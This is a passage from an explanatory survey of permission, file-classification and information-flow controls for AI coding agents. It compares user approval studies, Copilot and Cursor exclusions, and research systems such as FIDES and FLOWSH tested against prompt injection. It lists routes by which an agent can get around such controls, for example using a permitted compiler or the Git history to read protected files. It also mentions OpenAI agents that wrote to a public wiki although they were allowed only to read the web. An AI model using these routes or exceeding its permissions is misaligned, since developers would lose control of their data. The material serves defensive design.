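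One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Condition | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time on permissions |
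|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Review by a model first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s, including writing the rules |

Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups. The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action, after adjustment. It blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time compared with approving every action.

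The rules protected people less because most of them, 114 of 140, were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every request for private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of these requests without hindering the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask".

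People also approved actions that they had said minutes earlier they never wanted. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they wanted the assistant to take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. Participants in the group with rules later received prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had individually marked "never", and they approved 24. A survey answer such as "I would never grant access to sensitive data" may therefore poorly predict what someone will do at a prompt.

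No real money or data was at stake in the study, and developers might behave differently from the participants. The four categories were broad, and most contained both wanted and unwanted actions, which may also have pushed people towards "ask". Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules, but the result was similar without them. An ask rule for `git push` has the same limitation as the participants' "ask" rules, because its protection depends on the answer the developer gives later.

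### Approval must apply to the call that runs

Even a careful approval is useful only if the harness executes the call that the user approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) derives this requirement partly from European payment rules. Those rules require the authentication code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and recipient that the payer sees, and changing either one invalidates the code.

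For an agent, the harness can create a complete description *Δ* of the proposed call and compute its digest *h*(*Δ*), a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the description changes. The approval stores the digest. A call with description *Δ*′ may run only if

*h*(*Δ*′) = *h*(*Δ*).

The approval should also expire and work only once, and the agent must be unable to produce it. If the user grants a broader permission, every argument must match what the user approved, except those the user expressly left open within stated limits. *ZeroGate* (2026) applies the same principle to approvals that a service issues before an action is due, so a changed recipient or request body requires a new approval.

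Approval of the push would need to include the identifier of the commit (recorded change) and the actual address of the remote, because the command's text specifies neither. The branch name refers to whichever commit is latest when Git runs, and the remote's name refers to an address in Git's settings.

Kodathala and colleagues used a proof tool to verify that their design enforces exact matching and single use, under three stated assumptions. They did not test the design with people. Exact matching leaves the judgement about the task to the user. If the developer in run B approves the push by mistake, exact matching still allows that push.

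### An answer must not rewrite other people's rules

An answer to a permission prompt can change the permission rules as well as allow or deny one call. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" answers this way. The answer may also come from a source other than the developer, such as a security plugin, a team's approval service or a person using a phone app. A party trusted to approve a test run should not also be able to remove the developer's rule against pushing.

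Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, worked out which changes a harness can safely accept. Let *M*(*R*) be the set of actions denied under policy *R*, counting every check that reads the rules, including a sandbox. The developer starts with policy *R*₀, and later answers may turn it into *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. The developer's restrictions survive if

*M*(*Rₜ*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀) for every *t*,

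which means that everything denied at the start stays denied.

The safe limit depends on whether the harness records who wrote each rule. Without such records, any deny rule might be the developer's, so the harness may accept an update *u* only if

*M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*).

The update can add restrictions or allow something that was previously subject to a prompt, but it cannot permit anything currently denied. With records, a party can also remove its own restrictions. If *R_c* stands for the rules written by party *c*, the harness may accept an update from party *e* only if

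*M*(*u*(*R*)*_c*) ⊇ *M*(*R_c*) for every party *c* other than *e*.

A security plugin could then withdraw its own ban on a command, but the command would stay blocked if the developer had also banned it. This second limit assumes one party's allow rule cannot cancel another party's denial. Fei and colleagues proved that both limits are tight, meaning no safe harness with the same information can accept more.

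They also found that when an "always" answer is saved as an allow rule, the rule must either cover only the call in the prompt or not outrank any of the developer's deny rules. Claude Code's permission check meets this condition because it applies deny rules first. A sandbox that reads the same allow rules needs a separate check, since a new allow rule can widen the sandbox's limits.

To test the theory, Fei and colleagues predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive in thirteen permission designs from ten agent systems. They based each prediction on what an answering party could change, how the system combined matching rules and whether it recorded who wrote each rule. They ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source code or a model of the policy. All thirteen predictions were correct, including five written down before they ran the systems. Five designs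 preserved the restrictions, seven did not, and one preserved them in its permission check but not in its sandbox.

Enforcing the limits would disrupt few existing extensions. Of the 2,227 plugins Fei and colleagues examined from Claude Code's marketplace, only two send policy changes with their answers, and both would continue to work.

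## Permissions that depend on a file's classification

A developer can also settle some questions in advance by sorting files instead of commands. In the simplest design, someone puts each file, repository or database record in a class, and the harness looks up the class when the agent tries to read it. If *c*(*f*) is the class of file *f*, and *A* is the set of classes open to the agent, the agent may read *f* only if

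*c*(*f*) ∈ *A*.

Two classes are often enough, one open to the agent and one closed. In the date-test repository, the developer would mark customers.csv as closed and leave everything else open. The harness would refuse to give the model the file's contents in both run A and run B, without having to determine whether the developer or the outsider's issue had prompted the attempt.

### Who assigns the class

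Administrators can exclude files from GitHub Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, by listing their paths under a feature called content exclusion, which comes with the Business and Enterprise plans. A repository's list applies to everyone in the enterprise who uses Copilot there. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* explains that organisations and enterprises can add their own lists, which a repository's administrators can see but not edit. A developer therefore can't restore Copilot's access to a file that the company has excluded.

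Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, leaves more to the developer, who writes patterns for the files to block in a project file called .cursorignore. According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, the editor also blocks the agent's access to .env files, the .git directory and everything the project tells Git to ignore. The agent cannot loosen the list itself because its file tools and the sandbox both block changes to .cursorignore, according to a reply in *Clarification request*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum.

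In both products, the agent can read any file that matches no pattern, including files that someone forgot to list. A project can reverse this default for part of its code. Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, has a *cursorignore* file that blocks the whole folder of third-party code and then allows a few subfolders by name. The developers wrote in a comment there that they still wanted to find a less restrictive rule. Blocking everything by default prevents accidental disclosure, but someone then has to allow each folder the agent needs.

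The patterns classify a file by its path, regardless of its contents. One of GitHub's sample patterns excludes every file whose name begins with "secret". It would exclude a harmless file called secretary.py but not a settings.py that contains a password.

### Where Copilot and Cursor apply the class

GitHub introduced exclusions for code suggestions and chat before it extended them to agents. In April 2026, GitHub said the exclusions did not apply to the command-line version of Copilot, the Copilot coding agent, or Agent mode in code editors. An administrator could therefore exclude customers.csv from Copilot's suggestions, but an agent in the same editor could still open the file.

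Coverage has since grown one feature at a time. GitHub (2026) added exclusions to Copilot's code review in June. By August, GitHub no longer listed the coding agent as an exception in its documentation, but did not say there that the agent now respected exclusions. On 2 September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support for exclusions in the Copilot app and the command-line version.

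The documentation still listed the command-line version and Agent mode as exceptions on 11 October, according to *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026), an article about hiding part of a research program from a coding agent. The September announcement is better evidence about the command-line version, but it did not mention Agent mode in editors, so it is safer to assume that exclusions don't apply there.

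Exclusions have gaps even in the features that support them. GitHub warns that an editor may indirectly pass on information from an excluded file, such as the types and definitions that appear when a programmer hovers over a name. Exclusions also don't apply to symbolic links or repositories on remote file systems.

In Cursor, the answer depends on how the agent reaches the file.

| Route to an ignored file | Does the ignore list block it? |
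|---|---|
| Cursor's own file tools | Yes |
| A sandboxed command in a Git repository | Yes |
| A sandboxed command in a folder without Git | No |
| A command that the user has allowed to skip the sandbox | No |
| Outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | No |

The help page warns about terminal commands and MCP tools in general. Cursor's staff added the exception for sandboxed commands in *Documentation feedback*, a forum thread from June 2026. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, commands on the user's allowlist run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's file limits don't apply to them.

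In *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* (2026), a user ran the same test in two folders and reported different results. Cursor's staff, who had already mentioned the Git condition on the forum, replied that the difference was intentional. They explained that the sandbox has to find ignored files to block them, and without a repository to mark the limits of the project, it might have to search an entire home directory. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, also describes finding and covering these files as the slowest part of Cursor's sandbox on Linux.

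The user accepted the reason but objected that Cursor gave no warning. They proposed that the sandbox should not start if it cannot enforce the list. That would be safer, because the developer who wrote the list has good reason to think it works.

Some products enforce a file's classification through operation-based permissions. They list the files that are closed to the agent, and the harness refuses particular tool calls based on that list. Docker, for example, derives deny rules for its agent's file tools from a file called .agentsignore. It resolves symbolic links and alternative spellings of a path before comparing the path with the list.

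### When a class is wrong or out of date

A static list becomes outdated as the project changes. If someone renames customers.csv to clients.csv, a pattern with the old name no longer matches. If a test script copies some of its rows into a new file, the agent can read the copy because nobody has classified it. When someone corrects Copilot's exclusions, the change can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already running, unless the developer reloads it. Blocking access to a file also does not remove text that the agent has already read into its context.

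A classification can also be too strict. In *Agent Sandbox missing certain files*, a forum thread from November 2025, a Cursor user reported that programs in the sandbox could not find files they needed, including .env files. Cursor's staff said the default list excluded those files and suggested editing it. But the same list controls the agent's file tools, so a developer who gives a program access to .env also gives the agent access.

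### Predicting what the user would allow

People might maintain better classifications if software learned their preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant for travel, finance, health and other everyday matters. For each piece of data a tool requested, such as a passport number, participants could always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it.

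The researchers then built a model to predict these choices. It combined a language model with a recommendation algorithm. The language model used the person's earlier decisions and personal details, such as their age group and how much they valued privacy. The recommendation algorithm added predictions based on people with similar histories. The researchers tested the model on 7,563 decisions in which participants had chosen "always" or "never".

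The model correctly predicted the user's decision for 85.1% of requests. It granted 15.2% of the requests that the user had refused and denied 14.8% of those the user had allowed. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the 25.9% of requests on which the model was most confident. A system that relied only on those predictions would still have to ask the user about the other 74.1%.

The model was only 66.9% accurate when it had none of the person's earlier decisions. Participants had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test, so a rule that always shared data would have been right slightly more often, but it would also have released everything people wanted to withhold. With decisions from one to four earlier queries, the model's accuracy was 77.7%.

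A false denial leaves the assistant without data it needs or leads to another prompt, while a false grant gives a tool data that the user wanted to keep from it, and a later correction cannot retrieve that data. Users' decisions about sensitive data were often harder to predict. The model denied 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users had allowed, and granted 28.6% of the requests for employment details or travel history that users had refused.

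Users' choices are also an imperfect standard. Participants who wrongly believed that a tool needed some data agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a model trained on such answers can learn the same mistake. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with phone apps. The language models in the study matched the majority's decision on up to 86% of tasks, but agreed with some individuals only 27% of the time. When people reconsidered decisions where they had disagreed with the model, they preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Following a person's stated preferences more strictly could make the decisions less safe, because people tended to grant too much access.

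Neither study tested coding agents, and Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model. In a company, the developer's preference may also be the wrong thing to predict, because a customer contract or a software licence can forbid disclosing a file even if the developer would share it.

### A compiler that must read what the agent must not

Roy describes a case in which the files' classification is clear but the products cannot enforce the resulting rule. Roy's group uses a coding agent on a solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. Groups that write such solvers commonly start from open-source code and add their own models of materials and chemical reactions. Those models may contain unpublished research, or be held under a licence that lets the group publish results but not share the algorithms. If the agent reads the files, their contents enter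 a transcript that leaves the machine.

Putting the files in a closed class would protect them, but the solver does not build without them. The agent is useful because it can edit the solver, build it, read the compiler's error messages and correct its edits. Roy therefore wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read the protected files.

In this rule, "the agent" covers the model's context, its file tools, the shell and every program the shell starts, including the compiler, which runs under the same user account. The compiler's read of a file differs from the agent's only in its purpose and in where the contents go. The compiler turns the file into machine code on the same computer, whereas the agent's read puts the text into the model's context.

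Four mechanisms govern the agent's access to files. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that determines its user account and which folders it can reach. The harness's permission rules match the text of a command and a path, and its sandbox matches a path. An instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, can state the whole rule in plain language but cannot enforce it. The other three can enforce rules, but none of them can specify which program is reading a file.

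### Fifteen routes to a protected file

Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the model and worked out which mechanisms would block each one in the group's configuration.

| Covered by | Routes | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Ordinary commands that print the file or convert it to another text format |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | Indirect reads through the shell, an interpreter, a link or another name for a program |
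| Permission rules alone | 1 | The agent's built-in tool for reading files |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler, a build script, the version history, a hook or an outside tool server |

The container blocks none of the ways to reach the protected files, because those files are in the project folder that the agent needs. The sandbox blocks more of them than the permission rules do, because it checks which file a process opens even when the command's text hides the path. But the harness's built-in file tool runs outside the sandbox, so only a permission rule can stop that tool from opening a protected file.

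The five uncovered routes all use programs that the configuration already permits. For example, a compiler can print a source file instead of compiling it. The build only works if the permission rules allow the compiler and the sandbox lets it open the protected files, so the agent can use the compiler to read them. The agent can also read earlier copies of the files from the Git history, which no rule in the configuration covers.

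The table records what each mechanism can express, not how often it would stop an attack. Roy filled in 60 cells, one for each combination of route and mechanism. Four came directly from the rules and five from the vendor's documentation. Roy inferred another 21 from that documentation and from how shells work. The remaining 30 follow from the container including the protected files and the instruction file enforcing nothing. Roy tried two of the routes with decoy files, and the harness blocked both. The other thirteen were not tried. No one else checked the classification.

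### How the deny list grew

The group also kept a list of commands that the agent could not use on the protected material. The list protected the same directory and the same file throughout five weeks of revisions.

| Version | Rules | Different command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | – |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
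| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The list still had gaps at the fourth revision, even though the number of new names was falling. Roy had blocked fifteen commands from reading the directory but had forgotten to block them from reading the single file. Each rule pairs one command with one target, and the rule language cannot express that both targets need the same protection. The group now generates the rules from a single inventory, which prevents this inconsistency but does not close the five uncovered routes.

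The restrictions also blocked other work. Roy found 64 refused commands in seven weeks of session records. Of these, 54 were chains of commands in which only one part had matched a rule, but the harness refused the whole chain, including the harmless parts. Only four refusals mainly concerned protected files, and none blocked ordinary work on those files. The records omit refusals by the built-in file tools, so they cannot be used to calculate an overall refusal rate.

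### Deciding by purpose or by program

Roy's rule has a precedent in purpose-based access control, which allows or refuses access according to what the data is for. Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, designed such a system for personal data. An administrator arranges purposes in a tree, with general ones such as marketing above specific ones such as marketing by email. Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, *AIP*, and a set of prohibited purposes, *PIP*. The system permits access for purpose *p* only if

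*p* ∈ *AIP*↓ − *PIP*↕.

The downward arrow adds all purposes more specific than those in the set, and the double arrow adds both the more specific and the more general ones. If a company allows direct marketing but prohibits marketing by email, a request to use an address for direct marketing in general fails, because that purpose could include email. A request for a purpose that nobody has listed also fails, which is the opposite of the default in Copilot and Cursor.

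For the solver, the protected files would be accessible only for the purpose "build". It is difficult to determine the purpose of a particular read. Byun and Li considered asking the requester, registering each application for a fixed purpose, and inferring the purpose from context. The instruction file resembles asking the requester, because it relies on the agent's cooperation. An exception for build commands resembles registration, which fails here because a compiler can serve several purposes. Byun and Li chose to check a stated purpose against facts about the user's role and the system. Roy points out that the harness has no such independent facts, since the agent writes the whole command that the permission rules inspect.

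An operating system can instead base file access on which program is running. W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described this approach, called type enforcement, in 1985. An administrator assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, then fills in an access matrix with a column for each type instead of each file. SELinux, a security system built into Linux, works this way and can move a process into a new domain when it starts a particular program. The compiler could then run in a domain that can read files of the protected type, even though the agent's domain cannot.

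Type enforcement would stop the agent from reading the source directly, whatever command it used, so it would replace most of the deny list. But it requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and ordinary users of a shared research machine do not have that control. It also would not stop the agent from running the compiler in a mode that prints the source.

The same problem affects ActPlane, a 2026 research system that Roy considers the closest to meeting the rule's requirements. ActPlane tracks every process descended from the agent and applies the agent's restrictions to it, so the compiler can't access the protected files and the build fails. Exempting the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can then run the compiler and read its output. Roy concludes that a sufficient check would have to both prevent a process from gaining access by starting a privileged program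 and limit what that program returns. None of the systems Roy surveyed did the first.

### A separate build service

An ordinary user can approximate the rule with a trusted broker, a separate service that runs the compiler for the agent and returns a filtered reply. The protected files belong to a second user account that the agent cannot access. The agent can ask the broker to build a particular revision of its code, but it cannot change the build instructions or add options.

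This blocks direct access to the files and stops the agent from choosing a compiler mode that prints them. The filter then becomes the main protection. A compiler's error message often quotes the line it rejects, which may come from a protected file. The broker can reveal very little by replying only "pass" or "fail", but the agent then loses the information it needs to correct its edits. Returning the full message lets the agent continue its edit, build and fix loop, but may also give it protected code.

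With a broker, a person must also be responsible for the build instructions, because an agent that could edit them could make the build print a protected file. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. If the group is still developing the protected models, the broker removes the loop that made the agent useful. Roy's group chose to keep its existing arrangement. It accepts that error messages may quote protected lines, and it has not blocked access to protected files through the compiler.

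### Opening a file and releasing its contents

Denning's distinction between access to an object and the later flow of its contents also applies to file classes. The solver's compiler needs permission to open the protected files, but rules about opening files can't control which lines appear in an error message, so releasing those lines requires a separate decision.

The finished program can also disclose protected information, because it contains the numerical constants of the protected models and may contain the names of routines and source files. Removing the names reduces the disclosure, but the constants remain because the solver needs them to run. Roy permits the agent to receive both the program and ordinary error messages, so the group's rule limits disclosure but does not prevent it.

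The date test could expose customers.csv in the same way. Suppose the developer blocks the agent from reading the file but lets the test program read it, and a failed test prints a customer's name and date of birth. The harness adds that output to the model's context as the result of an approved command. The file's classification controls access to the file, but it doesn't apply to the output unless the system carries a label from the file to everything derived from it.

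## Labels that follow data as the agent uses it

Information-flow control labels the contents of customers.csv and applies the same label to anything derived from them, including the output of a failed test. Before an action such as a request to a server takes effect, a check compares the label with the destination. This lets an agent work with a confidential file instead of being denied access to it.

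### How labels combine

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes labels with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, so the set for public data contains everyone.

These labels form a lattice of the kind Denning described. The ordering ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. Untrusted data needs more restriction than trusted data, so T ⊑ U. A smaller set of readers is more restrictive than a larger one, so

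*R*₁ ⊑ *R*₂ if and only if *R*₁ ⊇ *R*₂.

The join of two labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two inputs receives the join of their labels:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

When an agent combines two inputs, the result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If the developer and a tester may read one file, and the developer and an accountant may read another, then only the developer may read a report that draws on both.

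Anything in the context can affect the model's next output, so the system keeps one label for the whole context, the join of the labels of everything the model has read. Every tool call the model proposes gets that label. In the date test, suppose the developer's request is trusted and public, issue 412 is untrusted and public, and customers.csv is trusted but only the developer may read it.

| What the model has read | Context label |
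|---|---|
| The developer's request | (T, everyone) |
| Also issue 412 | (U, everyone) |
| Also customers.csv | (U, {developer}) |

The context label never becomes less restrictive by itself, even if the agent makes no further use of the issue.

### Rules for acting on labelled data

Two policies use these labels, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*:

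- The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the context that produced the call is trusted, along with every argument that matters.
- The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

Both are cases of one test. The policy for a tool sets a maximum label *π* for the call and a maximum label *πᵢ* for each argument. If the context has label ℓ and argument *i* has label ℓᵢ, the call may run only if

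ℓ ⊑ *π* and ℓᵢ ⊑ *πᵢ* for every *i*.

Under the confidentiality policy, prompt injection by an outsider can still make the agent send a message, but only to people who are already allowed to read its contents. The integrity policy stops untrusted text from triggering the actions it covers, but doesn't limit where the agent may send secrets when its context is trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues require tools that send data out to satisfy only one of the two policies. A developer can then ask the agent to send customers.csv to an accountant who is not on the list of readers, provided that the agent has read nothing untrusted. This exception is a form of robust declassification. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally defines this property to mean that an attacker who can interfere with a program learns no more than one who can only watch it.

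Costa and colleagues reason that a release from a trusted context is presumably intentional. This reasoning holds for attacks by outsiders, but a model can also misread a trusted request and send a file to the wrong place. Designers can drop the exception for trusted contexts to catch such mistakes, but this requires more approvals for releases the user wanted.

In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell that enforces such rules. In their example configuration, the project folder accepts data with any label, `.git/hooks` accepts changes only from a trusted context, and a public server accepts requests from a trusted or public context. These rules give the following results for the date test.

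| Proposed action | After the request alone | After issue 412 | After customers.csv as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source code | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Change `.git/hooks` | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Send a request to a public server | Allow | Allow | Ask |

If the agent had read customers.csv but not the issue, all three actions would go ahead, the last of them because of robust declassification.

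Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, an agent that had read the issue could no longer repair trusted code. Here the edit succeeds, but the edited file becomes untrusted. An agent that opens the file in a later session also becomes untrusted and again needs approval to change the hooks. The rule does not protect the code itself, because the edit still goes ahead if text in the issue leads the agent to add a hidden flaw.

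### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Under these rules, reading a single issue restricts the agent for the rest of its session. Two 2025 systems that brought information-flow control to agents, FIDES (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft) and CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues), reduce this problem by using Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern. In this pattern, one model plans and calls tools, while a separate model without tools processes untrusted text.

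When a tool returns data that would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so nothing in the emails can influence the decision to forward them. It can also have the second model summarise the emails, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable.

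Some tasks require the planner to learn what a variable contains. FIDES offers two ways to do this:

- The planner can inspect the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label.
- The planner can ask the second model a question with a restricted form of answer, such as yes or no.

A policy may let the planner act on a second model's yes-or-no answer about untrusted text, because one bit leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. To support such policies, FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. The types are ordered by how much information they can hold: a Boolean, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. An attacker may still cause the second model to give the wrong answer.

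CaMeL is stricter because the model writes its plan as a program before it reads any untrusted data. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. Issue 412 therefore cannot add a step, but fixing the date test requires steps that depend on the issue. The agent has to learn what is wrong before it can choose a file to open, and each test failure affects the next edit. With FIDES, the planner would probably have to inspect the issue and accept the untrusted label.

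Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt injections. With GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding policy checks reduced it to zero. FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same kind of checks, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

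AgentDojo does not label its data, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This made the labels unusually accurate. The result shows that the checks stop these attacks when the labels are right, but not how often someone without a list of the attacks would label the data correctly.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent contacts one server when a private record contains "yes" and another when it contains "no", anyone watching the servers can learn the answer, even though the agent sent no part of the record. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would require banning nearly every externally visible call after the agent reads secret data.

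Kolluri and colleagues later built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

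Endorsement makes the user's reading of the text more important, because a developer who endorsed issue 412 without noticing the planted passage would remove the restriction on changing the hooks. The theory adds a condition called transparent endorsement, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) presents as the mirror image of robust declassification. Under this condition, secret information must not influence whether the system endorses an attacker's value, or which value it endorses.

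### Why a shell is harder

A tool for sending email has a fixed meaning, so the harness can find the recipient and message in its arguments and check their labels before the email is sent. The harness cannot rely on the same check for a shell command such as `npm test`, because the command's text does not determine which files it opens or which programs it starts.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed instruction files from 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 16% cannot be checked by looking at a single call, because they depend on the order of operations or the movement of data between them. Rules of this kind, such as one that data read from .env must not reach the network, appeared in 81% of the projects.

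ActPlane attaches labels in the operating system's kernel and carries them between processes, files and network connections. It increased the running time of agent workloads by 1.9% and of Linux kernel builds by up to 8.4%. FLOWSH also monitors the operating system, but it lets users approve exceptions and stores file labels so they survive a restart. Kim and colleagues found neither feature described in the ActPlane paper.

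A much simpler option is to label every shell result as untrusted and confidential. This is safe, but one harmless `ls` would then leave the agent with the most restrictive label possible.

### How FLOWSH handles a command

FLOWSH works out a command's label from what the command does while it runs:

1. The harness supplies the command and the agent's current context label. FLOWSH starts the command in a sandbox that can reach the rest of the machine only through monitored file access and a network proxy.
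2. A monitor in the kernel records each file that the command, or any program it starts, opens. The proxy records each server they contact.
3. FLOWSH joins the labels of all these inputs into a single label for the command.
4. Before the proxy forwards a network request, FLOWSH checks the label so far against the rule for that server.
5. File changes go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks its final label against the rule for each changed file. It then applies the changes or asks the user.
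6. The command's output and the files it changed receive the final label.

For a command *c* that opens the files *F* and contacts the servers *E*, the final label is

ℓ(*c*) = ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ⨆_{*f* ∈ *F*} ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ⨆_{*e* ∈ *E*} ℓ(*e*).

The arguments have their own term because the planner may pass hidden variables to the command, as in FIDES.

Suppose the test program opens customers.csv and prints a customer's name when it fails. FLOWSH cannot interpret the program, but the monitor records that it opened the file, even though the command does not include the file's name. The printed name therefore carries the file's label. When the output enters the model's context, only the developer may read that context. If the agent has also read issue 412, it now needs approval to contact a public server.

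FLOWSH treats files and network requests differently because it can discard a staged file but cannot recall a request after sending it. It even checks requests that only fetch a page, since the address can contain confidential data. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki although they had permission only to read the web.

When the proxy blocks a request, the command continues without it and FLOWSH gives the agent an identifier for the blocked connection. The agent can include this identifier in its next command, and FLOWSH asks the user for approval before running it. An approval covers only that server, label and command.

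For files, the user accepts or rejects all of a command's changes together. For example, if a command renames an ordinary file and updates the name in a protected settings file, applying only the permitted change would leave the settings pointing to a file that no longer exists.

FLOWSH stores each label with the file itself rather than with its path. This addresses two weaknesses of the static lists in products such as Cursor. A link to customers.csv leads to the same label, and if the agent copies rows into a new file, that file gets the label too. Commands in the sandbox cannot remove labels, but programs that the developer runs outside it can, and FLOWSH relies on them not to.

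### How much it saves, and what it blocks

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with four other arrangements:

- The lax sandbox permits everything.
- The standard sandbox copies two Claude Code profiles. It protects sensitive settings files and limits the network to common development sites.
- The strict sandbox blocks all writing to files and allows connections only to package repositories.
- Naive information-flow control labels all shell output as untrusted and confidential.

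The agent, running on GPT-6.2 Sol, attempted 17 knowledge-work tasks, such as sorting GitHub issues and scheduling meetings from emails, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It attempted each task three times under each arrangement.

In one setting, the harness requested approval for every call that the arrangement could not guarantee was safe. A simulated approver refused exactly the calls that an attack had influenced.

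| Arrangement | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its task completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

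Those ratios depend on which commands needed approval in the lax sandbox. That sandbox guarantees nothing, so the harness requested approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file. Claude Code and Codex let many such commands run without asking, so switching to FLOWSH would probably spare their users fewer approval requests. The researchers also labelled Terminal-Bench's task files as trusted and public, so FLOWSH had less to block than it would in a repository of private code.

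Some of FLOWSH's failures had little to do with labels. It failed 86 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs, 21 of them because the task needed a server or other program to keep running in the background, and FLOWSH stops every process when its command ends.

In the other setting, nobody was available to approve actions. The harness ran whatever the sandboxes permitted, while naive labels and FLOWSH blocked any action they could not show to be safe. The attack tests assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once an injected instruction entered its input.

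| Arrangement | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive labels | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH's result does not depend on the model resisting injection, so it is stronger evidence than a test in which the model ignored the attacker. But all the attacks tried either to change a protected file or to send out confidential data, and the policy forbids both. None tried to damage the project's own source code, which the policy lets the agent edit even when its context is untrusted.

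The knowledge tasks also show where FLOWSH still needs a person.

| Data the task required | Runs completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 |
| At least one untrusted and one confidential input | 6 of 27 |

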